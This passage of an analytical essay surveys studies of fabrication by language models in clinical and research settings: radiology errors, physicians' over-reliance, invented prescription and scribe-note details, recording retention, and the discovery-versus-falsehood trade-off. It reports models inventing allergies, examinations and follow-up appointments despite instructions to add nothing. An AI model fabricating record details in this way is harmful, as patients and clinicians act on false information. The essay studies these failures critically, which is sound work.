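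None of these studies asks which wrong answers could hurt a patient. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, do. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, and a radiologist marked every option that could plausibly lead to real harm, delay or serious mismanagement. They counted an error as dangerously overconfident if it was risky and the model mostly kept to one answer when they repeated the question. The averages are percentages of all questions:

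| What the model received | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages retrieved from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of that site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

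The clinician's explanation reduced dangerously overconfident errors by four-fifths, and most of that improvement remained when a distracting sentence was added. Ordinary retrieval helped much less, and the multi-step search improved accuracy without reducing overconfident errors. Wind and colleagues call the third condition "conflict evidence", but it is a mild test because the clinicians knew the correct answer when they wrote the explanation, and one distracting sentence does not reproduce a scientific dispute. In Han and colleagues' study, the pages directly contradicted each other, and their order alone lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points.

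Good evidence also made errors less frequent but no less severe. About 45% of the wrong answers in each of the first three rows were high-risk, so expected harm fell only because there were fewer errors.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In principle, a doctor can catch a model's mistakes before they reach a patient. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a retrieval system running on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

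The physicians also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and their judgment strongly predicted what they did next. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician abandoned that answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. Real citations that don't establish the point can be as hard for doctors to catch as misdescribed cases are for judges. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so questions with convincing sources may have differed from the rest in other ways.

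The study doesn't compare easy cases with disputed ones. Every question came from an exam dataset and had one correct answer, so none was contested in the way the breast cancer questions were. The team labeled questions as easy, medium or hard, but the reliance results aren't broken down by difficulty, and a hard question can still have a settled answer. Apparent support might be even more common on disputed questions, because a model can usually find a real study on either side, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

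Other experiments also suggest that doctors do not always catch AI errors. *AI Consilium (2026)* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system displayed a visual explanation. None of these results shows whether an error is more likely to go undetected in settled or in disputed care.

### Which errors cost more?

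One argument is that errors on settled care do more harm because the patient loses a treatment that is known to work. Wang and Chen received an answer from GPT-4o-mini that drugs to prevent blood clots don't significantly reduce deaths among people with leg pain from narrowed arteries. The Cochrane review had found that the drugs cut the risk of death by 24%, though the true effect could be much smaller. If 100 in 1,000 such patients would otherwise die, a 24% reduction would prevent about 24 deaths. A pharmacist or another doctor can also check an error like this against a known standard.

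The opposing argument is that errors on disputed care are harder to catch. In Oseledchyk and colleagues' study, a breast cancer specialist had to sort the 40 disagreements, which a family doctor could hardly have done between appointments. But these errors may do less harm, because a patient who gets the "wrong" treatment loses little if both options work about equally well.

These effects could cancel out. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about settled care and fabricates something in 10 of them. Doctors miss 2, and each costs a patient 100 days of healthy life, for a total of 200 days. In 1,000 answers about disputed care, it fabricates something in 50, and doctors miss 40. If each costs only 5 days, the total is again 200 days. (All these figures are hypothetical.)

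The second total depends heavily on the options being close, and often nobody knows whether they are. When a panel makes a weak recommendation on good evidence, it has usually compared the options and found little difference between them. When the evidence is poor, one treatment may be much worse than the other without anybody knowing. At 20 days lost per missed error, the total for the disputed answers would be 800 days. So the argument that errors in disputed answers do little harm holds for only some weak recommendations, and a hospital would need the grades for both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence to tell which.

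A false claim of certainty can do another kind of harm, even when the options are equally good medically. When a recommendation is weak, the choice can depend on the patient's own priorities, such as avoiding surgery or living longer. A patient who reads in a model's answer that doctors agree on surgery may never learn that she had a choice.

On current evidence, I expect the worst single errors to involve settled, effective treatments, but the studies can't establish whether errors about settled or disputed care do more harm in total. Wind and colleagues measured risk but didn't compare the two kinds of care, and the studies that did compare them measured only agreement or wording.

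### An accepted treatment that killed patients

A settled answer can also turn out to be wrong. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo. In 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

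A model that recommended flecainide to these patients in 1985 would have agreed with common practice, and a doctor would have had little reason to question it. A test written that year might have counted a warning against the drug as an error. After 1989, the same recommendation would have been dangerously outdated. Textbooks would still have contained the old advice, much as research tools kept repeating the abortion standard after the Supreme Court overruled it.

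Such reversals are not rare. Tayebi Arasteh's data include 395 once-standard practices, taken from a published catalogue, that randomized trials later overturned. We can't tell from the catalogue what share of accepted practice will be overturned. Doctors had trusted the heart drugs because suppressing the extra beats seemed bound to help, although no large trial had shown that it saved lives.

Models can make the same kind of inference. In the breast cancer test, they inferred that an immunotherapy given before surgery for one type of tumor would also work after surgery, although trials of that use had already failed.

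## Invented details about one patient

Guidelines cover whole classes of patients, but a doctor also has to know facts about the individual patient, such as which drugs he takes and whether he has any allergies. These facts are very specific, and most are settled, since he either has an allergy or he doesn't. Researchers who grade invented details about patients by severity find that they range from trivial to life-threatening, so a fabrication about a settled and specific fact is not always dangerous.

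### What general knowledge cannot supply

A model can learn from its training data what aspirin does, but not whether a particular patient can safely take it. Only the patient, his record, or a clinician who has examined or treated him can confirm that. Each source has information the others lack. The record contains his laboratory results, only he knows whether he took his tablets this morning, and only the doctor who pressed on his abdomen knows how it felt.

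A model can use general knowledge to guess that a patient has "no known allergies". Most people have no drug allergies, so the guess is usually right, but it is wrong for the patients whose allergies a doctor needs to know about. Guessed details also tend to look ordinary, so a reader has little reason to doubt them.

### Three tiers of fabrication on prescriptions

Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, tested how well four models read handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Each model read 200 prescriptions three times and copied the contents into a form. Two people had independently transcribed every prescription to provide the ground truth. If a model filled in a field that the doctor had left blank, that counted as a fabrication. The team sorted fabrications into three tiers:

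- Tier 1 covers invented medicines and wrong active ingredients for real ones, which "can directly harm a patient".
- Tier 2 covers invented clinical values, such as a diagnosis, a vital sign, an allergy or a laboratory test. The team calls these "clinically misleading".
- Tier 3 covers invented administrative fields, such as the name of the clinic, which are "wrong, not dangerous".

These are the totals for each model's 600 readings:

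| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Fabrications per reading | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 790 | 381 | 2.95 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 833 | 474 | 3.06 | 14.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 595 | 325 | 2.28 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 892 | 770 | 3.69 | 16.4% |

The blended rate is the share of a model's entries that were false, regardless of subject. It comes from a finer count of individual fields, so readers can't calculate it from the other columns. Somil and colleagues keep it only for comparison with earlier results. They argue that a single rate counts fabrications equally even when their consequences are very different, and that readers can't tell from it whether it reflects a handful of events or many.

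The results support them. Claude Opus 5 looks almost twice as unreliable as GPT-5.6 by the blended rate, but GPT-5.6 produced more fabrications in the most dangerous tier. Most of the difference between their totals comes from administrative fields, such as clinic names, where Claude Opus 5 invented about twice as many entries. A pharmacy that chose by the blended rate would be giving those fields a lot of weight.

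Muse Spark 1.2 fabricated least in every tier, but it also skipped the most fields that a human could read. Leaving a medicine off the list can hurt a patient too, so its low counts don't make it the safest model. The models that most often attempted messy handwriting also filled in blank fields most often. Claude Opus 5 filled in 21% of them, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6.

Most of the fabrications in tier 1 were wrong active ingredients. Indian prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model has to supply the ingredients. The choice of brand is specific to one patient, but the brand's ingredients are the same for everyone who takes it, and a pharmacist can look them up without seeing the prescription. So most fabrications in the most dangerous tier concerned facts that are less specific and easier to check than a patient's blood pressure.

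The tiers are only a rough guide to harm, because an entry's tier depends on which part of the form it belongs to. An invented allergy is always in tier 2, although it could keep a patient from a drug he urgently needs. A misread dose isn't in any tier, since it counts as a reading error in the benchmark. The team also assigned the tiers in advance and did not ask clinicians to judge the harm each fabrication might have done.

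### Summaries of emergency visits

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) took doctors' notes on 100 adults whom a San Francisco hospital had discharged. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now very old, to summarize the notes without adding anything. Emergency medicine residents then compared the summaries with the notes, calling an error an inaccuracy if the note contained the correct information and a hallucination if the information was nowhere in the note.

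| | GPT-3.5-turbo summaries affected | GPT-4 summaries affected | Where GPT-4's errors were most common | Average potential harm of GPT-4's errors (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% | Plan | 0.70 |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% | Plan and other events | 0.42 |
| Omission | 50% | 47% | Physical examination | 0.67 |

Only a third of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, but most of the errors were mild. A senior emergency physician scored each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential death). The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions, one of which left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response to a possible stroke. The third was a hallucination that scored 6, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient with a migraine had vertigo "likely due to a stroke".

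The average can be low even when some errors are that serious. Nine errors that score 0 and one that scores 6 average 0.6, about the same as in this study. The scores also only rank harms by severity. Death scores 7, but it is much more than seven times as bad as the brief anxiety or discomfort that scores 1. The average is therefore a poor measure of expected harm, which depends heavily on the few worst errors. One physician did all the scoring, after the rest of the study was complete, and another might have scored the errors differently.

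The measured hallucination rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the researchers used them, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations, including the supposed stroke, filled the resulting gaps. In a real emergency department, GPT-4 would have had the missing text. Still, patients' records often have gaps for other reasons, and GPT-4 filled these despite instructions to add nothing.

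Another 11 hallucinations were details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. In one summary, GPT-4 invented follow-up with rheumatology and neurology. A patient might believe the summary and wait for appointments that didn't exist.

### Notes written by AI scribes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to check drafts of their own notes during a trial in the summer of 2024. They rated the risk each error would pose if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

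Of the 356 notes that the physicians checked, 64 (18%) left out something important and 41 (11.5%) contained a hallucination. Hallucinations were more often serious than omissions. Nine of the 41 hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. Overall, 5.3% of notes contained an error with one of these top two scores.

The physicians' examples show that equally specific errors can differ widely in severity. Advice about substance abuse that the doctor never gave scored 0. A false statement that a patient was taking methadone scored 3. A false statement that a patient had diabetes scored 4, as did an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. However, the physicians were volunteers who used their own judgment, and nobody tested whether two of them would give the same error the same score.

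A larger study found a similar pattern. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Only 191 sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations, but 84 of these (44%) were major, compared with 17% of omissions. Omissions were much more common, so major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations, 286 to 84. The researchers all worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

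Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for patients and colleagues. Williams and colleagues also found many of GPT-4's hallucinations in the plan. This pattern fits Doshi's argument that harm depends on whether a patient can act on the false content. In a small Japanese study, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, 5 of 6 outright inventions were major, compared with 5 of 12 hallucinations that mixed up the context.

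These studies seem to conflict with the emergency department study, in which hallucinations had the lowest average potential for harm. Nearly half of GPT-4's hallucinations in that study either filled gaps in the redacted notes or added advice about when to return to the hospital. This may partly explain the difference, since such advice is often harmless even if the doctor didn't give it.

The standard that reviewers apply can also change the results greatly. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors and rated the importance of each. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of the 5,898 possible errors rated medium or high, and a third model decided when they disagreed. At least one error survived in 31% of notes. In a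 sample of 115 notes, the figure was 28%, but it rose to 97% when one of the reviewing models was told to judge as a doctor might before signing. Comparing rates from different studies therefore can't show which scribe is safer. Comparisons between kinds of error within a single study are more reliable, though the reviewing standard can affect those too.

Few researchers measure severity. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 such studies and found only one that analyzed the risk to patients.

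### Equally specific, but not equally serious

Fox and colleagues' reviewing models also rated the importance of each error. These are five kinds of false detail that the scribes added:

| False detail in the note | Errors found | Rated highly important |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| A physical examination during a remote consultation | 42 | 33 (79%) |
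| The patient's name or sex | 93 | 49 (53%) |
| An exact date for something like "yesterday" | 44 | 2 (5%) |
| A calendar year for a vaguely dated symptom | 21 | 0 (0%) |

Each of these details concerns one patient, and most have a clear right answer, but the share of important errors ranges from 0% to 93%. The same error can be counted more than once. The ratings are also debatable, because the models rated only 2 of the 44 invented dates highly important, while the team graded 12 of them critical using a written clinical rubric.

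*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that got nine dates of birth wrong and recorded one patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies. A wrong date of birth can attach a note to the wrong person, but staff have other ways to identify a patient. The allergy error is harder to catch because a hospital cook who reads that a patient has no allergies has no reason to ask.

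The harm an invented detail does depends partly on the decisions people base on it. The scoring in *AI Consilium*, a benchmark from October 2026, reflects this. Models write second opinions on difficult published cases, and each opinion gets 0 to 3 points on each of eight criteria, including factual accuracy, management and safety. An opinion scores 0 for factual accuracy if it includes a clinically significant invented fact, such as a test result, without labeling it as a hypothesis. If the list of possible diagnoses, the final conclusion or the treatment plan relies on that fact, the matching criterion is capped at 1.

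If a model invents a high potassium level in an otherwise perfect opinion, the opinion loses 3 of its 24 points when nothing else in it depends on the number. It loses at least 9 when the possible diagnoses, the conclusion and the treatment plan all depend on it. The benchmark's designers feared that without this rule, an opinion could make up for a critical false fact by being coherent, complete and well formatted.

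The rule makes scores reflect harm better, but imperfectly. The penalty is the same whether the invented result leads to a harmless extra blood test or to a dangerous drug, and it doesn't depend on how likely a doctor is to notice the invention. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. An AI judge scored most of the opinions, and in validation its scores for the final conclusion differed from physicians' by 1.67 points on average, nearly as much as the 2 points that an otherwise perfect conclusion loses under the cap. For factual accuracy, the average difference was 0.63 points.

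Specificity alone doesn't determine how harmful an invented detail is. A laboratory value and a clinic address each concern a single document, have one right answer, and can't be worked out from general knowledge. A doctor may change a patient's treatment because of a false potassium level, while a false address at the top of a prescription will usually do nothing. But the false address could delay treatment if a laboratory sends an urgent result there, and the false potassium level may do no harm if a nurse is about to repeat the test. Sorting fabrications by field, as RxScribe Bench does, is therefore better than counting them all equally, but the harm from an error in the same field can depend heavily on the setting.

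### Checking against the source

Facts about patients may be the easiest to check automatically, because the source is often available. A program can compare a potassium level in a note with the laboratory's record and flag any difference, which requires no medical knowledge. If programs checked every detail this way, fabrications about patients could be frequent and still cause little harm.

There is good evidence for this. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93% of statements in hospital summaries. In their own study, the reviewing models upheld 32% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements and 25% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6% of the suspected omissions. They attribute the difference to the fact that a reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, while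 deciding whether a note should have mentioned something takes judgment. In a companion study, AI judges were good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but did little better than chance when content was missing.

A check is only as good as its source, however. In one of the recorded consultations, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the recording was inaudible at that point. The scribe wrote that he was allergic to aspirin, which doctors give to people who may be having a heart attack. A program could flag that the transcript doesn't support the allergy, but only the patient or an older record could show whether he has one. Another scribe filled in an inaudible name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. (The scribes in this study had no access to patient records, which would normally supply the name.)

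The transcript also leaves out much that is true. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that therapists write some of their notes from watching and handling the patient, from measurements or from the chart. Checking the transcript can't confirm these details. After a doctor has edited a draft, it may contain both her own observations and the scribe's inventions, and neither will be in the transcript.

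Most of the checking falls to the doctor who signs the note. In Taylor and colleagues' trial, physicians left 15% of 960 drafts unedited. Some of those drafts probably needed no changes, so the unedited drafts were not necessarily unread. But a doctor who sees thirty patients a day may not remember by evening whether a particular patient mentioned an allergy. Chanda and colleagues also found that physicians sometimes give up a correct judgment when a wrong answer looks well supported.

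### When nobody keeps the recording

The best chance to catch a detail that an AI scribe invented often lasts only a few weeks, because clinics and vendors delete the recordings. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and that Microsoft's scribe stores them for up to 90 days. UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. Jane, which makes software for clinics, deletes them by default as soon as its scribe has drafted the note, which may be before a doctor has read it. By contrast, Commure's *data retention policy* provides for keeping audio and transcripts for six years.

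American hospitals commonly delete recordings of private conversations, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinics have a reason to do this, since the recordings could leak or end up in a lawsuit. But deletion removes the evidence that an automatic check would need. Patients usually can't supply it either, because they can see their notes but typically not the recording or transcript, according to Oman Observer.

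Once the recording is gone, later readers have to rely on the note. Doctors often copy text from earlier notes, and Fox and colleagues cite a finding by Wrenn and colleagues of 54% to 78% duplication across successive notes in hospital records. If a doctor copies a false aspirin allergy from one note into the next, a program that compares the two notes will find that they agree. The same problem arises when a false statement gets into a trial transcript.

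An invented examination is much harder to correct than an invented test result or allergy, because a laboratory keeps its own results and a doctor can ask a conscious patient about allergies again. One AI scribe described a patient's rash after a telephone consultation in which the doctor had said she couldn't examine it. If another doctor reads that note three months later, after the rash has healed and the clinic has deleted the audio, she won't be able to tell from the note that nobody examined the rash.

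## Research questions that nobody has answered yet

Somebody can look up a patient's potassium level, but what dark matter is made of is still unknown. A model that wrote only what its sources support could never help answer an open question like this, and a guess that would be dangerous in a medical record may be welcome in a laboratory. This is an argument for tolerating more unsupported statements at the frontier of research than elsewhere. The argument is strong when somebody can test a guess easily and everyone knows that it is a guess, and much weaker otherwise.

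### How many false proposals come with each discovery

The theorem about rare facts treats every unseen statement as equally likely, and therefore very unlikely, to be true, so it almost rules out discovery. Das and Srivastava make the same assumption and find that more training data can't eliminate hallucination as long as the model goes beyond the data.

Real science isn't like this, because existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, from November 2026, Arda Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide all possible statements into three groups:

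- Observed statements appear in the training data.
- Candidate statements don't appear there, but the data make them plausible without settling whether they are true.
- Arbitrary statements don't appear there either, and the data give no reason to believe them. Nearly all of them are false.

A compound that closely resembles known ones might be a candidate, while a random string of chemical symbols would be arbitrary. Discoveries come from the candidates. If the candidates that a model proposes are true with an average probability of *g*, then on average

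$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{false proposals}} = \frac{g}{1-g}$$

With *g* = 0.5, 100 proposals contain 50 discoveries and 50 falsehoods, or one falsehood per discovery. With *g* = 0.1, they contain 10 discoveries and 90 falsehoods, or nine per discovery. A model can improve this ratio by proposing candidates that are more likely to be true, but Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that this pushes it towards incremental science.

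The formula counts only candidates, but a model may also produce arbitrary statements. If half of its new statements are arbitrary and *g* is 0.1, then 100 new statements contain about 5 discoveries and 95 falsehoods, or 19 falsehoods per discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove an upper and a lower bound on discovery, and both depend on the monofact rate:

- Discoveries can make up no more of a model's output, on average, than the sum of the monofact rate and the miscalibration, times the chance that the likeliest candidate is true.
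- They make up at least the monofact rate minus the miscalibration, times the chance that the least likely candidate is true, times the share of the model's new statements that are candidates.

Both bounds also include small correction terms, which this example ignores. Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, the miscalibration is 0.03, candidates have a 10% to 50% chance of being true, and half of the model's new statements are candidates. Discoveries then make up between 0.85% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.17) and 11.5% (0.5 × 0.23) of what the model writes.

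That is a wide range, and the researchers concede that it is hard in practice to estimate how likely candidates are to be true. The proofs also assume that the model never gives a candidate exactly the same probability as a statement it has seen. This assumption seems to conflict with Guo and Li's result that a model short of memory should treat some false statements exactly like facts. The bounds are more useful for their direction than for their numbers. They imply that the one-off facts that raise a model's minimum rate of fabrication also give it more room to discover things.

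### Guessing new materials and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two fairly small open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model had to give a compound's exact chemical formula from its elements, some target properties such as stability, and a description of the crystal structure that left out which atom was which. Training used a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy.

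A monofact here was a combination of elements that appeared exactly once in the training set. The team built training sets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. This is how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in 16 tries:

| Monofact rate | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without the crystal structure | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain was similar in both rows, and most of it came from monofact rates above 50%. A training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, which could explain the gain. To rule this out, the researchers built sets that all covered the same 5,000 combinations, and discovery still rose with the monofact rate. When they repeated the second stage of training three or five times on the same data, miscalibration grew with the monofact rate and the benefit disappeared, consistent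 with the theory.

The model also made many wrong guesses. When given only the elements, it found 13.9% of the materials, and each set of 16 tries contained almost 14 different formulas on average, so it proposed about 98 different formulas for every one it got right. This may exaggerate its failures, because the test accepted only one recorded formula per question and some of the others might also be real materials.

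In the DNA task, the models saw a sequence of 200 bases and had to find the single edit that would change its activity by specified amounts in three types of human cell. Each base can change into any of three others, so there are 600 possible substitutions alone. Each model trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with worked reasoning. Both found more of the exact edits as the monofact rate rose, whether they had one try or 16. But a model trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate of its DNA data made no difference there.

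On unseen materials from the 2024 copy of the database, a higher monofact rate increased both discoveries and false proposals. On the newer materials, at least 98% of gpt-oss-20b's output was already new at every monofact rate, so extra discoveries replaced false proposals.

In both tasks, the researchers could check every guess against a recorded answer. A chemist who had 98 formulas and no recorded answer would have to test them.

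### The price of testing a guess

If *g* is 0.1, researchers have to test ten candidates on average to make one discovery. Suppose each test uses $5 of computing time. Each discovery then costs $50. If each test is instead a clinical trial that costs a hypothetical $20 million, each discovery costs $200 million, and the patients in nine of the ten trials receive a treatment that doesn't work. The model's guesses could be equally good in both cases.

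Tests also make mistakes, which matter more when the guesses are more speculative. Suppose a test passes 95% of true candidates and 5% of false ones. If *g* is 0.1, then 1,000 candidates include 100 true ones, of which 95 pass, and 900 false ones, of which 45 pass. About a third of the apparent discoveries are false. If *g* is 0.01, the share is 84%. Speculative guesses therefore need a test that almost never passes a false candidate, and few fields outside mathematics have such a test.

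### A proof that a computer can check

In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Other researchers then showed that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true.

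On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than it allows. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, the Lean version gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper.

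If the model had first written a hundred false proofs, Lean would have rejected them all and little would have been lost, so a high failure rate is tolerable. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI release that month solved 372 major open problems, but that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That percentage isn't *g*, because a model can make many failed attempts at one problem. But the failures on the other problems wasted computing time without adding false theorems to mathematics.

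In an article about another OpenAI proof, on the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American wrote that a Lean check "all but guarantees" correctness. The main remaining danger is that the formal statement might not mean what people think. A person has to check this. Szeider did so for the October result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

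Lean also doesn't check what people say about a theorem. Szeider calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such an input. A chatbot that told a programmer 3-SAT is now quick to solve in practice would be wrong, and the valid proof would make the mistake more believable.

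Other mathematicians can add protection by proving a result in their own way. Two researchers posted simpler versions of the refutation within days, and Cook (2026) described a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the announcement. Anthropic had also published its own proof.

Some proofs are hard to put into Lean even when no specialist doubts them. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a proof with a step showing that a combination of a few fast computations is itself fast. The blog's earlier account of the proof left out this step because it is so obvious, but formalizing it is very complicated. OpenAI released its proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory without a Lean version, and posted one later.

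### Questions without a quick test

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. False answers to open-ended questions are also more harmful because they can't be checked quickly, so people may act on them long before anyone can show that they are false.

A good example is whether routine prostate screening does men in their fifties more good than harm. Many prostate cancers grow slowly, so a trial has to follow the men for years. If a model tells doctors and patients that screening clearly saves lives, or clearly doesn't, they have to decide what to do before a trial can show whether the claim is true. Doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide after heart attacks were also acting on a plausible guess, and patients died before a trial showed that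 it was wrong.

A question about dark matter may take just as long to settle, but a wrong guess about it can't poison anyone. It can waste money and careers if physicists build a detector for the wrong particle, though they can limit this waste by first checking the guess against existing observations.

Some questions have no agreed test. For example, no experiment or proof can show whether judges should read a constitution by its original meaning. For such questions, *g* has no clear value because the formula requires every candidate to be either true or false. A model's new argument may still be useful, since readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

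### Invented evidence for an open question

The case for tolerating guesses doesn't extend to invented evidence. "Blocking this protein might slow the disease" is a conjecture, and it isn't a fabrication if the model labels it as one. "In a trial of 212 patients, blocking this protein slowed the disease by 30%" is a fabrication if nobody ran the trial, even if later research shows that the protein matters. The protein's role is an open question, but whether the trial took place is settled and specific. The ratio of discoveries to false proposals doesn't justify inventing a trial, because later research can't make it true that the trial happened.

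Invented evidence can do damage even when every candidate later gets a perfect test, because it affects which candidates researchers choose. Suppose a laboratory can test ten compounds and picks the most promising, each with a 20% chance of working. On average, it will find two that work. If it relies on invented results and replaces five of them with compounds that have a 2% chance, it will find an average of 1.1. The tests will still reject every compound that doesn't work, but the laboratory will have lost almost half of its discoveries and may never find out.

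Some kinds of false evidence are easier for readers to catch than others, as in court filings. Anyone can search for a reference, though Linardon and colleagues' test showed that checking that its link works isn't enough. An invented measurement is harder to catch because a reader may need to see the raw data or repeat the experiment. A real paper cited for something it doesn't show falls in between.

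If an invented reference gets into a published paper, other authors may copy it into their own bibliographies without looking for the original. Someone who searches for the title will then find several papers that cite it, which makes it look real. Models may also learn it from those papers.

### When models read invented citations

Invented references can also affect AI systems that read and summarize research. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested this with 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They gave models the claims with a real citation, an invented one or none, and another model judged whether each response was a hallucination.

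Adding an invented citation to a true claim made all seven models do worse, by 3 to 22 percentage points. These are the hallucination rates on true claims for four of them:

| | No citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% |

This result is surprising because the citation was supposed to support the claim. Khurana and colleagues conclude that a source's apparent authority can lead models to deny correct facts. But real citations also raised the hallucination rate on true claims in six of the seven models, and the journal's prestige made almost no difference. If models were deferring to authority, we might expect a famous journal to have more effect than an obscure one.

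A mismatch between claim and source may be part of the explanation. The researchers took half of the citations from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated in 7% of its responses to legal claims with citations from law, compared with 36% when the citations came from other fields. The judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B, that could not check whether a source existed. It may sometimes have marked a sensible objection to an irrelevant source as a denial of the claim.

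Legal claims were the most robust overall, and general knowledge claims were the least. With an invented citation, hallucination rates on true general knowledge claims ranged from 35% to 77% across models. On false claims, invented citations made Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini less likely to err, and three other models more likely to.

Khurana and colleagues' figures don't support their statement that an invented citation on a true claim is the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24% of such claims, compared with 42% of false claims that had no citation. The seven models tested are also small or inexpensive, so the strongest models may be harder to mislead.

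All the claims in the study had known answers, and the scientific ones came from exam questions, so it gives no direct evidence about open research questions. It suggests that a false reference can disturb how a model handles undisputed facts.

### False explanations of established science

Models can also miss errors in established science when the text contains no distracting citation. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested this with highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. A model made each answer false by reversing a statement or replacing a key term. For example, it changed "DNA" to "RNA" in an answer that said cells sometimes copy their DNA incorrectly when they replicate. Human annotators kept 1,001 altered answers that were coherent, relevant and wrong according to scientific consensus.

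In the version published in March 2026, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) report these accuracies for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now very old:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Say whether a single answer contains an error | 67% |
| Pick the false answer from a pair | 60% |
| Find the replaced term | 47% |
| Restore the original term once its place is marked | 28% |

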